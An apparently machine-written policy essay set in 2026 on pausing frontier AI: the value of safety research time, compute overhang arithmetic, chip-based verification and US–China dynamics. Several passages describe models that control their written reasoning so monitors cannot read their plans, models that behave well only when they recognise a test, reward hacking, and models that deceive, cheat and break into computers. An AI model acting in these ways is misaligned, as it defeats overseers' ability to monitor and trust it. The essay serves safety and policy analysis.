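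At the New York hearing, at least, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies about both cataclysmic risks and their liability when a model causes serious financial harm or death. She was dissatisfied with the answers to both. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who made their names exposing harmful uses of AI, explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did turn from present harms to the medium-term future.

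The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones, and nobody has to choose between addressing one or the other. Hugging Face was a real victim, and Gebru's principle that companies should answer for what they deploy fits the case well. Futrelle (2026) drew the lesson "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively" in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation.

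### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take AI's power more seriously than Gebru and Bender do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal even though both transformed society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. The label has critics on both sides. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, while Watters, a critic of AI, rejects the term in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

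They argue that a new capability takes a long time to change the world because companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers of something like a self-driving car also have to test it in real conditions, where data on failures takes time to collect and people may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were a valid worry but that he expected AI's effects to take decades. If he is right, society can adapt without a pause.

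Ordinary businesses fit this picture. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article from November 2026, contrasts OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on unsolved mathematical questions with a bank that still could not build a chatbot that could sort out a transfer. AI companies fit it less well because they can use a new model in their own research at once, without waiting for customers or regulators. In an August essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI can accelerate research well before it can do all of it.

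### Resilience instead of prohibition

Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can misuse a model without making the organisational changes that companies need. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

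Some critics of a pause consider prohibition brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier would fail and society would have no other defenses ready. These critics accept some delays, since testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far.

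They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI might not be normal. They describe him as worrying that new abilities emerge which even the developers did not expect. It is hard to build defences against an unknown attack, and a pause might provide time to build them.

The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both sides. No criminal chose the target, so controls on misuse would not have prevented it. Better security might have, and OpenAI's repairs afterwards were an example of resilience. Resilience works when society survives the first failure and learns from it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this would be possible with superintelligence, so the choice between resilience and prohibition depends largely on whether they are right.

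## What the extra time would be used for, and what could be lost when a pause ends

In the earlier calculation, a year's delay had to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.37 percentage points to save lives on balance. Researchers disagree about whether a year of safety work would reduce the risk that much, and about how much of the gain would remain after a burst of development when the pause ended.

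### Why a year might be worth more now than in 2023

Amodei says that pausing in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

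NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four uses he has in mind for the extra time. One is operational work to fix weaknesses in monitoring, sealed test environments and data handling. The other three are alignment research, better testing, and interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside models.

Operational work is the most predictable of these, as Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes suggest, and interpretability is much less predictable. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers were now on the right track towards something like a precise MRI scan of a model, but that AI was well ahead of their understanding of it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but doubts that operational excellence and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence.

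### Theory first, or one generation at a time

MIRI spent years on alignment theory in the belief that theory has to come first, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail once a system is strong enough to defeat them. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critical forum post, describes Anthropic's strategy as nearly the opposite. The company stays at the frontier, tries out ways for weaker models to check stronger ones, and hopes that AI of roughly human ability will help align its successors.

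If theory is the bottleneck, an extra year may help very little. Holden Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) warned that nobody could put a timeline on the breakthroughs that alignment needed, and that even decades might not be enough. But a pause could be useful without producing a finished theory. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) starts from the weaker claim that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives and keeps control only if alignment research gets more time.

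Today's models might also speed up alignment theory, since people could keep using them during a pause. AI has just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, mathematicians had stated that problem exactly, and a computer could check a proof. Nobody has stated alignment that precisely, so much of the work would be deciding what to prove.

Other researchers expect to learn mainly from new models, because some failures appear only once a model is capable of them. For example, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control the contents of its written reasoning better than earlier models could. This is an important weakness because monitors often read that reasoning to find out what a model is planning. Researchers could not have studied it properly in the earlier models.

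Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a problem for his argument here, because if researchers learned little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2029 by studying today's. His best reply is that current models already deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now study the behaviour they fear most. That is a good reason to expect useful research in the first year of a pause, but a weaker reason to expect it in the fifth.

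### Whether safety research is short of time, models or ideas

Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 suggest that plenty of useful work remains to be done. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents on its internal platform, where over 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the company's monitors blocked about 1 decision in 47,000 as the agents worked. A slower monitor, which examines records afterwards, flagged one or two per thousand for further analysis.

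One in 47,000 is a low rate, but over a billion decisions it comes to about 21,000 blocked actions. Staff could spend months working out which were dangerous and why the agents attempted them, and they would not need a new model or theory to do so. The figures do not include misbehaviour the monitors missed. Researchers could estimate how much there was, also using today's models, by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors caught.

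Anthropic also measured its use of computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026. Safety work received 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the compute that AI agents directed. One week may be unrepresentative, and safety research often needs less compute than training a large model. Still, Anthropic could have doubled the compute for safety without a pause by moving another 6 per cent to it. A full halt to its other research would free more than 15 times as much compute as safety work was getting, but it is unclear whether safety researchers have enough good experiments to use it.

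Results from Anthropic's latest models support the case for having newer models to study. On automated tests for misalignment, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the largest pretrained base, 2.67. If larger models are better aligned, a pause would keep people using less aligned ones. But according to IT之家, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would also get a low score. Researchers need better ideas for telling such a model from an aligned one, and neither more time nor a larger model guarantees that they will find them.

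The value of a pause also depends on how fast AI research is moving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, models would make what used to be four years of progress during a two-year safety project. AI may speed up safety research too, but a pause would let that research continue while capabilities stood still.

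### How an overhang builds up

While large training runs are stopped, an overhang builds up because factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better training methods, which they can test on small models.

Hernandez and Brown observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the two kinds of improvement multiply. If a developer has twice as many chips and a method that needs half as much compute, its next model can be as good as one trained with four times the compute under the old method. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute.

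Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared LLaMA models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

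This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three model families. Across them, the yearly gain ranges from 1x (no improvement) to 50x. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an earlier estimate of 3x.

Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, while training methods become six times as efficient each year and the stock of AI chips triples each year. The tripling is an assumption, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. After two years, methods are 6 × 6 = 36 times as efficient and the chip stock is 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. A run that uses the same share of the world's chips for the same number of weeks then has 36 × 9 = 324 times the effective compute of a run before the pause.

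Each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so in the formula above, multiplying effective compute by 324 adds only 0.168 × ln 324, or about 0.97 units of capability. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, so this increase equals about 1.8 years of normal progress.

The result changes if the pause also covers chip production or research on algorithms:

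| What continues during the two years | Growth in effective compute | Size of the jump, in years of normal progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production and algorithm research | 324 times | 1.8 |
| Algorithm research only | 36 times | 1.1 |
| Chip production only | 9 times | 0.7 |
| Neither | none | 0 |
| Both, but efficiency grows only threefold a year | 81 times | 1.3 |

If a two-year pause stops only the large runs, developers could recover nearly all of the postponed progress in one run afterward. People would have had two years to study the existing models and prepare, but the next model would be almost two years more advanced, and they would have seen nothing in between. This is a serious drawback if people can learn things from each generation of models that they couldn't learn from the previous one.

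By this estimate, freezing algorithm research shrinks the jump more than freezing chip production does. But a research freeze is far more intrusive, because a few people with a modest number of chips can do this research.

### Why the jump could be smaller or larger

Pausing the large runs might slow improvements in training methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

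Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

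If they are right, part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms results from growing compute, and the factor of 36 is too high for a period when runs stay small. But some of the missing gain would appear once large runs resumed. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because their largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and they did not study reinforcement learning.

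Other factors could make the jump larger. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. After a pause, they could rent a larger share, as well as newer chips. Developers could also use existing models to help improve algorithms during the pause, unless the rules prevented it.

A staged restart would avoid much of the danger. If each new run could use at most ten times the effective compute of the last, developers would need three runs to use up a 324-fold overhang, and evaluators could test the model after each run. Regulators would have to measure effective compute, because a limit on the number of operations would not account for the 36-fold gain from better methods.

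### What Anthropic's figures imply for compute limits

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 total. Holding training compute fixed would thus slow progress by about half. The estimated range for algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so their share of progress could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

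Anthropic has since provided evidence that algorithms matter a great deal. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with data that AI companies rarely share. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out that this is far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

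Anthropic previously supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says this threshold misses some capable models and left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended 10^25, the figure in PauseAI's proposal and the Sanders–Casar bill. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

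Even the lower threshold would not work for long unless regulators kept reducing it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months, or in about 25 months if the improvement is threefold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would also have to monitor more and more of the world's compute.

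The day after Kaplan's disclosure, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements based on compute. Another replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest, such as Fable, which may have used more compute. The correction is fair, so compute limits may still cover the most dangerous runs for a while.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested limiting pretraining loss instead, which is another way of expressing perplexity. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods as well as compute, but it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's published losses, together with scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, to show how much this matters:

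| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss is better, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, and so towards more reward hacking.

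A pause on large pretraining runs would have the same gap. Closing it would mean restricting reinforcement learning too, but safety researchers need to train models to test their methods. A law would therefore need an exemption for safety work, and developers would have an incentive to describe other work as safety research.

Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but developers can measure a model's final capabilities only after training it, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts. Capability scores are also noisy. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. Regulators should probably use compute to decide which training runs need permission,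 and the other measures to decide whether development may continue.

### What evidence would show how much safety a year buys

The companies' own pauses could provide some evidence. For example, before Anthropic starts its delayed pre-training run in January, it could publish what it expected to improve during the delay and by how much, and METR could check the results. Fewer blocked actions would not be enough evidence, because agents might have become better at avoiding the monitors.

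An experiment on an unchanged model would be more informative. Researchers could train hidden faults into copies of a current model, then ask auditors who did not know what the faults were to look for them every few months. If the auditors found 40 per cent of the faults at the start and 80 per cent a year later, they had probably needed more time. If they stopped improving after three months, they would need new ideas or stronger models, and a long pause would help much less.

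Developers could also test whether safety methods still work on stronger models. They could build a monitor using Haiku 5.5 and run it unchanged on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, with the same kinds of planted misbehaviour in each. If the monitor caught almost as much in the strongest model, work done during a pause would be more likely to remain useful after the jump at the end. If its success rate fell sharply, a jump of 1.8 years could undo much of the pause's gains, and a staged restart might matter more than an extra year of waiting.

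None of these experiments would directly measure the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Someone would still have to judge how much an improvement in detecting faults reduces that chance, and Yudkowsky and Amodei could look at the same results and disagree about whether a year of extra time had lowered it by 0.37 percentage points.

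## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

A company or country that will pause only if its rivals do needs a way to check that they have stopped. Research is hard to inspect, and a trained model is just a large file that anyone can copy. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so most detailed plans for enforcing a pause start with the chips.

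### Who makes the chips

Inspectors can count chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, describes how narrow the supply chain is. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the advanced processors in them, and two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory the processors need. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint.

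Memory and packaging (the stage that joins memory to processor) may be the best places to count AI chips. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor manufacturing. An inspector at a factory making high-bandwidth memory would therefore see mostly parts for AI chips, while one at a processor factory would have to separate them from parts for phones and other devices.

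In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries (Loizos, *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). A single company could restrict supply this way, but Chinese firms had already been renting chips in the region's data centres, which by one estimate supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Because firms can rent chips abroad, a chip's location does not show who is using it.

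Washington now requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese clients. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) adds that Alibaba is training its next models on chips it developed itself, so the restrictions may also be encouraging a supply chain that foreign companies cannot cut off.

### How many chips a secret training run would need

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieves about 40 per cent of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip does about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. The number of chips needed to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year is therefore

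10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 8,000.

To finish in 30 days, a developer would need about 96,000.

Each H100 AI chip draws about as much power as an average American home. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Anyone breaking the pause in a hurry would probably be caught, but would have a reasonable chance of avoiding detection if they could wait a year.

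The statistician Will Fithian, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, is reassured by the number of chips that frontier training takes. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a cheater with equally good methods could build a strong model on a much smaller cluster. The cheater would need more chips for experiments, and still more to get well beyond the models that existed when the pause began.

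Better algorithms make training runs easier to hide. The table shows what it would take to match the capability of today's 10^26-operation run if training efficiency improved sixfold a year (the estimate used earlier) or threefold a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold) | Chips for one year (sixfold) | Chips for one year (threefold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
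| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 880 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | 290 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 6 | 98 |

Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering any fixed threshold and find smaller clusters each time. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that every such policy may have a breakdown point, at which the training runs that matter are too small to police.

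### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well as chips. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would apply these limits everywhere it could:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
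| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban starts below the 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using models that already exist, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips, using faster, less precise arithmetic, could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would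 follow new chips from the factory to their destination.

Inspectors would also monitor declared facilities continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use could not be verified. If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and would no doubt take the other's veto as a sign of guilt.

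The research rules would cover work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on improving AI chips, and on training across scattered sites. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, and could place auditors in high-risk organisations.

A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the other members would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. Members could take the same action against countries outside the treaty, though those countries would not have agreed to its terms. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only by removing or disabling its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the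 precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on with its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, partly because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training. That view of existing models is much harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. A treaty signed today would also have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

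### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that puts more of the burden on the hardware. Their "hardwired pause" would work roughly as follows:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones.
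3. Meanwhile, governments register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody is using them for frontier training.
4. As the new chips become plentiful, governments phase out the old ones.

Inference-only chips are possible because inference and training need different operations. To answer a question, a chip only has to read the numbers that make up the model. To train the model, it also has to work out how each number should change and store the new value. An inference-only chip could leave out some training operations or have one model's numbers built permanently into its circuits.

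At least one company, the Toronto start-up Taalas, already makes chips of the permanent kind. Its first product, described in *Hardwired*, has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built into the silicon, and the company says it produces text about 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, although analysts worry that customers will be stuck with an obsolete model. A pause would remove much of that worry, since no better models would be coming. But Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by frontier standards, so the product is weak evidence that the method would work for something like Astra. The chip also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small additions that adjust how a model behaves, and regulators would have to decide how much of this to allow.

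Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan they helped to write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. They say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose a run well beyond today's frontier would need 500,000 chips for a year, and inspectors can reliably find any cluster of 1,000. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the run would need only 1,000 chips after about three and a half years. At threefold a year, that would take a little over five and a half years. For the pause to last ten years, efficiency would have to improve by less than about 1.9-fold a year.

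It might slow that much, because some improvements seem to depend on large training runs, which would have stopped. But the chip rules alone do not guarantee that, and a decade looks optimistic without limits on research.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused. It would let scientists train models in internationally governed "preserves", provided they declared their work. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that today's frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a rival model.

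### Which inspection tools exist

Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Some are much further along than others.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Available |
| Sales and tax records | Who bought chips | Available, but smugglers avoid them |
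| Resident inspectors | What a declared site is doing | Available, but intrusive |
| Slow connections between chips | That the chips cannot easily train a large model together | Feasible with present training methods |
| Location tracking through firmware, the chip's built-in software | Where a chip is | Needs an update that owners could refuse |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether an operator's records are true | Proposed |
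| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Not ready |

Tamper-resistant controls would make the biggest difference, because they would let inspectors monitor chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls robust enough to use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists open questions about how to build such controls. In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urged the US government to speed up their development.

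Simpler checks on exported chips could start sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) acknowledges that most of them rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or owner, who could falsify documents. Any single check can be evaded, but several together make smuggling slower and more expensive. This is much more useful against a smuggling ring than against a government that is helping smugglers.

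AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for better technology to verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This arrangement goes well beyond the embedded evaluators at Anthropic, whom the company chose itself. The inspectors would probably catch a known company that broke the rules, since hundreds of employees would have to hide the violation from them, but they would not find a secret laboratory. Each government would also have to let its main rival read the internal messages of its most valuable companies.

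### Scattered chips, hidden stockpiles and disguised training

A cheater could try to stay below the registration limit by spreading chips across many sites. Five hundred sites with 16 chips each would together have the 8,000 needed for the one-year run. MIRI's draft would count them as one cluster if they worked together, but someone would have to detect that they did. The chips would cost about $250 million at 2025 prices, so buying them discreetly would be hard. Training across sites is also slow over ordinary internet connections, though better methods could remove that obstacle. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and MIRI wants to restrict research on it for the same reason.

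Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. *The Closing Window* judges that new ones would be considerably easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If investigators found 99 per cent of a million chips, the missing 10,000 would still be enough for the one-year run. Better algorithms may more than make up for chips wearing out. If half of a hidden stock failed each year while algorithms became six times as efficient, the remaining chips could do three times as much as the full stock could a year earlier.

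Alternatively, a company could train a model in a declared data centre and record the work as inference. With present methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could require slow ones. They could also choose entries from the company's records at random and rerun them to see whether they got the same results. Suppose the company hides an 8,000-chip run among 800,000 chips, so that 1 per cent of its records are false, and that a rerun always exposes a false record. The chance of catching it with *n* checks is

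1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is 95 per cent for 300 checks. About 390 would give the 98 per cent that the earlier payoff calculation required when winning the race was worth 100. These are modest numbers, so disguised training may be easier to catch than a hidden stockpile, provided inspectors know about all the chips in the building and have a reliable way to rerun the work.

However, a company may not need to train a new model to get better results. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model can often do more if it uses more computing power to answer each question. The hardwired pause would allow this. As a stopgap, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making American companies spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. This would at least stop them from using it for their own research.

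### Research that needs few chips

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a small team with ordinary computers could discover a much cheaper way to train AI, and chip inspectors would see nothing unusual. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers working on an alternative to today's methods might escape notice. They reply that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, that most researchers obey the law, and that governments could offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. This would probably slow research a good deal, but less effectively now that AI systems can do some of the work.

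It would also mean monitoring people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, and they compare the rules to existing controls on nuclear secrets. Like other supporters of a pause, they reply that superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That reply will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, since they would see the pause as bringing immediate surveillance for a speculative benefit.

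### Whether there would be time to respond

Detecting a breach is useful only if other countries can respond before it succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause when one is six months behind the other. Both continue to acquire chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it started two years later, it would take only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips.

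As that time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both sides only until about month 19. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, it would never be worthwhile. The exact dates mean little because Gan assumed the costs and payoffs, and the model leaves out the danger of letting a rival inspect sensitive sites. But the growing need for monitoring is a good argument for limiting chip production during a pause, as the hardwired plan would.

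Nuclear negotiators call the time between deciding to cheat and succeeding "breakout time". *AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause around it, as negotiators did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

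## Whether the United States, China and other governments would agree

Opponents of a coordinated pause usually say that China would not stop. Supporters reply that stopping would be in China's interest, because no government wants a system it cannot control. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard* published before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, argues that no nation could survive an uncontrollable superintelligence and that the United States and China should therefore agree on binding limits.

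Both sides could be right, because a government may fear uncontrollable AI but expect to control its own, or doubt that anyone is close to building one that can't be controlled. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, Amodei said he expected both countries to keep developing AI "absent very strong evidence of danger". The incidents of 2026 helped change his mind about slowing down, but neither government has reacted as strongly.

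### How long the American lead is

Amodei argues in his September essay that until authoritarian governments agree to coordinate, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. His reasons, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), are that Chinese developers would take the alignment risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, China could "militarily dominate democracies".

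Suppose American companies lead their Chinese rivals by 8 months and slow to half their rivals' speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month, so it lasts 16 months, during which the Americans make 8 months' worth of progress. This gives them 8 extra months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped completely for 8 months. In general, if they move at a fraction *s* of their rivals' speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months, but the time gained is always *L* months.

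Estimates of *L* vary with the method. Kyle Chan, who researches Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China's best models were behind by "several months or more" on benchmarks for mathematics, programming and long tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth one to two years. The formula from Ho and colleagues used earlier gives a shorter lead. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability, which is roughly 8 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

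CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that President Trump said the US lead over China in AI was a year or more. Anthropic thinks Washington could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, though they would also give it more room to slow down.

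A lead of 8 months might allow a slowdown of more than 8 months. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, a complete American halt would also halve China's speed, and the lead would last 16 months. *America First*, a newsletter post, makes a similar argument about open models built outside the United States, but describes it as speculation. American companies could also give up some recent acceleration, such as the doubling of speed that METR estimated at Anthropic. If Chinese developers have had no such boost, the American lead would stop growing but would not shrink.

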